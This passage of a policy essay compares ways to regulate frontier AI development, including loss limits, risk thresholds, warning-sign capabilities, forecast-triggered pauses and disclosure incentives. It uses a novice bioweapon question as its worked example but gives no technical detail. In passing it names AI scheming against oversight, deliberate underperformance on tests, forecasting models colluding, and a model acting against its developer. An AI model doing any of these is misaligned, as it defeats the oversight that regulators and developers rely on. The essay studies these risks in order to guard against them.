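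Westover and Sheffield (2026) would regulate the work instead of the model. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, they want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather classify some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else. The restriction would cover reinforcement learning and the search for better methods, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each project, which is harder than measuring a model's loss.

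### What one number can decide

The main advantage of loss is that developers can forecast it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, whereas they cannot yet reliably forecast the answer to the virus question. A developer could state the expected loss before a run, check it throughout and stop if the model reached the limit. The answer would be a number, which leaves much less room for careful wording than a safety report does.

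Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A limit on loss would treat the two models alike, even though Magic's run cost about $500,000 and used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3, far below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

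However, the number contains no information about particular dangers. Two models with the same loss on computer code could differ completely in what they know about viruses, for example if one developer removed virology from the training data. An average also cannot show whether a model would deceive its developers.

The scale also doesn't show where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Companies could set a limit just below the level of existing models, on the grounds that everything beyond it is unknown. That is a reasonable precaution, but the exact figure would be as arbitrary as a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

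Lifting the limit would be harder still. Developers would have to show that they could monitor the next generation of models, and a perplexity score is no evidence of that. They would need tests for deception, an agreed standard of evidence and someone to judge the results. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies that kept to the agreement might have to stay below the first limit for years.

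## How to choose the questions: what the cases show

Under a limit on perplexity, developers would face a question they can answer precisely, but the answer would reveal little about any particular danger. Most other schemes use questions that are more directly about danger, and the answers are less certain. These schemes also differ in who chooses the questions and what happens when a developer cannot answer.

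| Case, and what it governs | Trigger | Who chooses the questions | When | Who checks | Effect of "we do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's test, 2023 (further training, release) | A powerful model exists | Officials, with new prompts each time | At checkpoints and before release | Officials | The developer fails |
| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 (training, release) | 10^24 FLOP to register, a permit at the frontier | The agency, within the bill's criteria | Before training and before release | Three officials with evaluators | Lost points, possibly refusal |
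| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 (training) | 10^22 FLOP | The treaty's drafters | Before and during training | American and Chinese inspectors | No effect, since the 10^24 cap ignores forecasts |
| Commerce rule, proposed 2024 (reporting) | 10^26 operations | The department, privately | Every quarter | Nobody routinely | Officials file the answer |
| Order 14409, 2026 (voluntary access before release) | Classified level of hacking ability | Government agencies, in secret | Before release | Government testers | Unpublished |
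| SB 1047, first version (training, release) | 10^26 operations | The legislature | Before training, then after | The developer, though the state could sue | Extra duties, and no training if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, in force (reporting) | 10^26 operations | The developer | At release, and quarterly for internal use | Nobody routinely | No set effect |
| SB 27, proposed 2026 (research compute, internal use) | 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion of research | The legislature | Monthly | Independent evaluators from late 2028 | The limits apply anyway |
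| EU AI Act and Code, in force (duties around training and release) | 10^25 FLOP | Legislators and the Code's drafters | Before, during and after training | The AI Office | The duties continue, and so does training |
| Anthropic's policy for Opus 4, 2025 (release, security) | The company's own capability thresholds | Anthropic | Before release | Anthropic | Stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 (development) | An agreed limit on loss | Developers jointly | Throughout development | Undecided | No passing the limit |

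Most of these schemes decide whom to question by counting operations. Outsiders mainly check what they can count, such as chips, operations or probabilities. Developers usually judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, although the AI Office can now test models too.

Most of the designs that could stop a training run let officials or treaty drafters choose the questions. The rules in force leave more of the choice to developers. SB 53 lets a company choose its own tests, and the EU's Code lets it choose its own pass marks. The most common response to uncertainty, found in SB 1047, the AI Act and Anthropic's policy, is to let the developer continue under extra duties.

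### Seven tests for a question

The troubles of these schemes suggest what a good question needs:

1. A written account of how the answer bears on some harm. Turner's test had none, so a developer could pass by correctly predicting a dangerous answer.
2. An answer that the developer can obtain by the deadline. SB 1047 at first asked developers to rule out abilities in a model they had not yet trained.
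3. An answer that an outsider can check. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic could not check it, because the company had redacted most of the key evidence.
4. Resistance to gaming. A developer should not be able to improve its answer without reducing the danger, as it could by switching tokenizers under a limit on perplexity.
5. A reasonable cost in money and time. An eight-week laboratory trial is cheap beside a frontier training run but too slow to repeat for every release.
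6. A safe way to deliver the answer. A full reply about biological weapons could help an attacker, and a reply about security could help a thief.
7. A way to revise the question that developers do not control. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new kinds of weapon as its models approached it, and SB 53's definition of an incident may have missed the summer's break-ins.

Five possible questions do very differently on the first four tests:

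| Question | Link to harm | Answer before training | Outside check | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many operations will the run use? | Weak | Yes | Yes | Fair, though distillation lowers the count |
| What loss will the model reach on unpublished text? | Weak | Yes | Yes, if outsiders hold the text | Fair |
| Will it do worse on biology tests than a model already on sale? | Moderate | Roughly | Yes, after training | Fair, if testers can detect deliberate failure |
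| Could it help a novice make a biological weapon? | Direct | No | Only with experts and trials | Poor, if the developer chooses the tests |
| How will you protect the model from theft? | Direct, for theft | Yes | Yes | Good, with inspections |

In the first four rows, the questions more closely linked to harm are also harder to answer. Rewording them would not change this, because a question gets closer to harm by depending on more things outside the company. The number of operations depends only on the developer's plans and machines, but whether a novice succeeds also depends on the novice's patience, access to materials and other sources of help, none of which the developer controls.

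The question about theft avoids this problem because it concerns the developer's conduct, so a regulator can insist on a good answer before training starts. But even a model that is well guarded against theft might be able to help a novice once its owner releases it, so questions about conduct cannot replace questions about capability.

Other criteria conflict too. Secret test items are hard to train for, but outsiders cannot judge whether a secret test is any good. An agency that can change a question in a week can easily keep it current, but can just as easily weaken it under lobbying.

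### Working back from the harm

Officials can choose questions by starting with the harm they want to prevent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Officials first decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts then map how a model could lead to the harm and estimate which capabilities would push the risk over that limit. Those capabilities become the thresholds that developers test for.

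Suppose officials will accept one additional successful biological attack by a novice per thousand years, and experts think ten novices a year would seriously try. A model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in ten thousand. No trial could directly measure an increase that small, since even the eight-week laboratory trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Officials would have to ask about something easier to observe, such as whether a model can find the errors in a novice's plan, and estimate how much that ability raises the chance of success.

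Regulators in other industries set such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in ten thousand. Engineers can test a pump or a wing flap thousands of times, but nobody has a comparable record of novices attempting biological attacks. If a hundred people a year would try, rather than ten people, the acceptable increase is a tenth as large.

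Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to be used to help set capability thresholds, and want companies to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. This seems the right way to use risk estimates. The final probability deserves little trust, but officials can later check the written reasoning behind it to see which step has changed.

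### Asking about warning signs

A dangerous ability may depend on simpler ones that appear earlier. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these "precursory capabilities" and defines them as skills without which the dangerous act would be impossible. Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A model cannot reason about undermining human oversight unless it can first reason that people are able to affect it.

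They propose arranging these skills in zones that lead up to a red line. They would have developers report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests found it, and they consider even the AI Act's two-week notification deadline late. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model approached the line.

For the biological question, a plausible warning sign is the ability to explain why a laboratory procedure has failed. Testers can measure this on an unfinished model with written problems, so nobody has to handle a pathogen. Companies have used similar warning signs for other dangers. Anthropic, for instance, treated the ability to navigate computer systems and acquire resources as simpler steps towards a model that could survive on its own.

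The main difficulty is showing that the warning sign must appear before the dangerous ability. A model might help a novice by finding a route around the difficult step, without ever needing to explain the failure. The gap between the two might also be too short. Suppose that, during the example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the warning sign appears at 2.0 × 10^25 and the dangerous ability at 2.6 × 10^25. A developer that tests after each quarter of the run would find neither at 1.8 × 10^25 and both at 2.7 × 10^25. Testing after each eighth would reveal the warning sign at 2.25 × 10^25, before the dangerous ability appeared. But nobody knows the size of the gap in advance, so nobody can say how often a developer needs to test.

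Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should lead on a preliminary consensus about which capabilities to list, and discusses having standards organisations formalise such lists. Developers know the most about the order in which skills appear, but they would be choosing the warning signs for their own models, so a regulator should be able to add to the list.

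### Making developers declare their assumptions

A developer that reports "our tests found no dangerous capability" is relying on beliefs that the report may not mention. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to list those beliefs and defend them, with outside experts reviewing the defence. They identify three for tests of an existing model:

- The testers have considered every important way the model could cause harm.
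- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous one.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Predicting the next model's capabilities requires seven assumptions. Three apply the assumptions above to future threats and warning signs. The other four are that warning signs must appear before the threats, that they appear early enough for testers to notice, that the developer tracks everything that improves its models, and that its forecasts are accurate.

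Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Testers can work with specialists who understand what an attacker would try, and can use a version of the model without safeguards, which ordinary users can't access. They see no comparable way to justify the assumptions about a model acting by itself, since the model might find methods that no person would consider. They also think no one can currently show that a warning sign must come before the danger, or that the gap between the two will be long enough.

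The proposal is based on argument rather than experiment, but later tests show why the declarations would be useful. On one virology task, a developer would have underestimated Claude Opus 4 if it had tested only the version trained not to refuse. The scores alone would not have revealed the problem, but a developer required to justify how it elicited the model's capabilities would have had to address it.

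The paper's proposed consequence is much harder to accept. Development of a high-risk system should stop if its developer cannot show that the assumptions hold with "very high probability". The paper acknowledges that many of the assumptions cannot meet that standard today, so a strict regulator would have to halt most frontier development. People who think the next generation of models could be catastrophic will see that as an advantage. A regulator that does not want a near-ban could still require the list of assumptions and attach a milder consequence to each one the developer cannot support. It would then have to watch for boilerplate, because a company can write "we believe our elicitation was adequate" about any test.

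### From principles to rules

How exact a question should be, and who should write it, may change as knowledge improves. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that a requirement can be specific if people understand the risk, know which behaviour reduces it and need legal certainty. They say the body that writes it should have the expertise and the right incentives, and be able to update it fast enough.

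A 2024 paper concluded that governments could already set specific reporting requirements, since officials know roughly which categories of information they need and companies have reasons to hold some of it back. It favored keeping duties to test models general for the time being, because methods of eliciting a model's abilities were changing quickly and a company's own staff usually know best how to do it.

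In the novice case, a statute would require developers to assess whether a model materially raises the risk of a biological attack. An agency would specify what they must report, such as the tools, the number of attempts, the scores and the version tested. Developers would choose the tasks at first. Once several tasks had proved informative, the agency could make them compulsory. The European arrangement already looks much like this.

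Starting with principles leaves developers to fill in the details, which they may keep vague, as SB 53 encourages them to do. Schuett and colleagues concede that developers' interests differ from the public's, but are unsure whether this favours rules or principles, since companies can exploit loopholes in either. Their approach also needs regulators who can recognise a poor answer. Regulations do not always evolve from principles to rules, since American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later became more principle-based.

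### Letting forecasts set off restrictions

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes replacing the developer's answer with forecasts from several systems built on frontier models and run by a government agency or its contractor. Each system could read a developer's code, training records and research notes but could not change them. It would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer's plans went ahead. A high enough estimate would trigger restrictions, most naturally a pause in development, and work could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Developers would need authorisation for training runs and releases whose forecast risk was above set levels.

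The questions have to be as exact as a betting contract. Abaluck's example adds a date, a death toll and a condition to the novice question. It asks for the chance of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The incident counts only if the model was a substantial cause.

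The evidence concerns ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Abaluck found that the best language models of 2025–26 scored better than those of 2024 and roughly matched the median member of the public, but superforecasters still did better. The proposal therefore keeps superforecasters involved until the models equal them. Abaluck also expects inside information to give the models an advantage, but presents this as something to test.

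A good record on everyday questions does not show that a system can judge rare disasters. Suppose one system puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a negligible difference, but a regulator might pause development at 1% and not at 0.1%. Abaluck would test the systems on related events that happen more often, such as scores on laboratory troubleshooting tests. That is sensible, but a system could predict test scores very well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often a high score leads to an attack.

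Abaluck also leaves the trigger level open. A 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for action, but the difficult decisions concern much lower figures. There must also be a rule for combining the risks. If the forecast is 2% for a biological disaster, 1% for a cyberattack and 3% for loss of control, a headline figure based on the largest risk would be 3%, but the chance of at least one of them happening is nearly 6% if they are independent.

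Developers might hide records from the forecasting models, and advanced models might collude with the forecasters. Abaluck suggests severe penalties for concealment, using a mix of forecasting models, and keeping their identities secret from the companies. These precautions help, but all the forecasters would still be built on frontier models, and the regulator is trying to establish, among other things, whether frontier models can be trusted. For now, the forecasts look more useful as a reason to send in human inspectors than as a way to decide permission automatically.

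### What to report, when, and to whom

The usefulness of an answer depends on who receives it and how early. For the period before training, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight items:

1. the expected start and end dates
2. the expected compute
3. a description of the training data, including any biological sequences
4. the expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold
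5. the plan for monitoring the model during training
6. the location, owner and size of the computing cluster
7. security measures
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

A regulator can check the items against one another. For example, a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 A100 chips takes at least twelve weeks, because those chips can perform at most about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in four weeks. If a developer declares that much compute on those chips in a four-week run, at least one of the figures is wrong. The cross-check is weaker for expected capabilities, since better data or a new method can make a model stronger than one would expect from its compute.

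*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter requirement. Developers would not need a licence, but they would have to register a model before release with basic facts and any test results they had, and review the entry twice a year. Such a registry is easy to run and tells officials whom to contact, but officials would get the information only after training, and developers would not have to run any new tests.

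*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different recipients different information. Governments would receive everything, including training methods. Independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards, as would other developers if they contributed their own reports. The paper's list for biology covers the biological data used in training, the results of dangerous-capability tests, how the testers modified the model, and how the company screens customers. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in an expert workshop similarly favoured sharing general insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies.

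*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove it has found a danger. Publishing the proof helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding disclosure produces more warnings but, over a wide range of conditions, also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel reduces the acceleration per public warning.

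Ding's mathematical model has only one laboratory and one rival, and Ding does not claim that any real safety warning has changed a competitor's schedule. The closest real case involves news of progress rather than a safety warning. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

Confidential reports have the opposite weakness, since the public cannot tell whether officials acted on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of publicity for an outside review: silence, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The developer could correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators kept control of the text. For the biological question, a reasonable default would be a public summary and a full confidential report, so that readers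 learn that a model can help a novice without learning which step it helps with.

### The novice question in three stages

"Could this model help a novice make a biological weapon?" is too broad for a form. It can be broken into seven narrower questions, each due when the developer has some way of answering it:

| Stage | Question | Acceptable answer | If the developer does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
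| Before | Which biological texts and data will the model learn from, and which have you removed? | An inventory by type and amount | Training waits for the inventory |
| Before | Will it do better on biology tests than every model already on sale? | A range for each score, based on a smaller run | The developer does the smaller run, and if still unsure guards the model as if the answer were yes |
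| Before | At which results will you pause? | Named tests, scores and amounts of compute | Training waits for the plan |
| During | Can the unfinished model explain failed laboratory procedures as well as a specialist? | Scores with margins of error on unpublished problems, from a version without safeguards | More frequent tests, with outside testers present |
| After | How much better do novices do with it than with the internet alone? | A trial, or evidence that it is no stronger than a model that has been through one | Release only with the safeguards for a model that can help, and no downloadable weights |
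| After | What did the tests leave out, and why is that acceptable? | A list of assumptions with evidence for each | The same safeguards, and an outside review |
| After | How often do skilled attackers get past the safeguards? | Hours of attack, methods and successes | Access for vetted users only |

Working back from the harm shows which subject to ask about, and warning signs show what to ask during training. The question about omissions comes from Barnett and Thiergart.

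Suppose the developer of the example model starts training on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 September. In February it spends about $250,000 on a run with a hundredth of the planned compute. The forecast from that run puts the model slightly below the best one on sale, but the range includes higher scores. So the developer secures the weights as if the model were dangerous, and training begins on time. At 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, the unfinished model matches specialists on questions about failed procedures. The developer tells the safety institute confidentially, pauses training as its plan requires, and resumes after outside testers have confirmed the security measures. In August, a trial of novices' written plans is as inconclusive as Anthropic's was for Opus 4, so the developer releases the model with the stricter safeguards.

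The developer never predicted whether the model would help a novice, and no official had to pretend that the developer could predict this. The biggest weakness is that the August trial leaves out the step from written plans to laboratory work, which the developer would have to state in its list of assumptions.

At the frontier, the question about known weapons already has an answer, since Anthropic has said yes for its strongest models. The same stages would apply to frontier models for new kinds of weapon. The original question remains open mainly for cheaper models that are catching up, and their developers can often answer it by comparison.

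### Making it worthwhile to find out

A duty to disclose can discourage companies from investigating their products. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show in an economic model that firms investigate more when they may keep bad news to themselves. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also the search for information. Kolt and colleagues raise the same worry about AI safety tests, though neither model is about AI.

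The effect depends on how much a developer pays for not knowing the answer. Suppose a definitive test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of clearing the model. If the test doesn't clear the model, the developer must add safeguards that cost $10 million. An honest developer that runs the test can expect to pay $8 million on average, with $1 million going to the test and $7 million to safeguards.

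| If the developer does not know | Cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials file the answer | $0 | $8 million |
| The developer adds the safeguards anyway | $10 million | $8 million |
| Officials refuse permission, costing $100 million in delay | $100 million | $8 million |

If officials record the answer but don't act on it, a developer saves money by not running the test. Requiring safeguards by default gives the developer a reason to test, since a good enough result would remove the requirement. That incentive disappears when the chance of clearing the model falls below 10%, because the developer is then better off installing the safeguards without testing. The public would still be protected, but officials would learn less about the model, so some tests should be compulsory even for a developer that has already accepted the safeguards.

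Refusing permission gives developers by far the strongest reason to test, but also the strongest reason to lie. A false "no" is worth $100 million to the developer under refusal, compared with $10 million under default safeguards. If officials catch one false answer in five, fines must exceed $500 million and $50 million respectively to remove the temptation. The EU's fines can reach $500 million for a large company, while SB 53's fall far short of $50 million. Refusal also punishes honest developers whose tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were in 2025.

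Requiring a smaller run first is gentler and produces evidence, because the developer can earn permission for the full run by training the smaller model and testing it thoroughly. But a dangerous ability may appear only at full size, so the large run should still have checkpoints even if the small model's results are clean. Closer monitoring burdens the developer little and so gives it little reason to investigate, though it depends least on the developer's honesty because outsiders see the results directly. Smaller runs and closer monitoring work well together during training, with default safeguards taking over at release.

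Liability can help or hinder disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, firms no longer care whether they reveal a risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Kolt and colleagues, like the workshop participants, want safe harbours that protect companies from legal consequences of reporting. Such protection should cover the report but leave the company responsible for the harm. Otherwise a developer could escape liability for a dangerous release by reporting the danger.

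Refusing permission outright makes most sense when the developer could easily answer a question but has not, as with the data inventory or the plan for pausing. Refusal is also easier to justify for models whose weights anyone may download, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

The hardest case is a model that might act against its developer. Safeguards against it have to withstand abilities that the developer has just admitted it does not know, whereas testers can roughly estimate the abilities of the people whom safeguards for the novice question have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart's argument for halting development is strongest here, because adding a safeguard does little to settle the question when the developer knows neither how strong the safeguard is nor how capable the model is.
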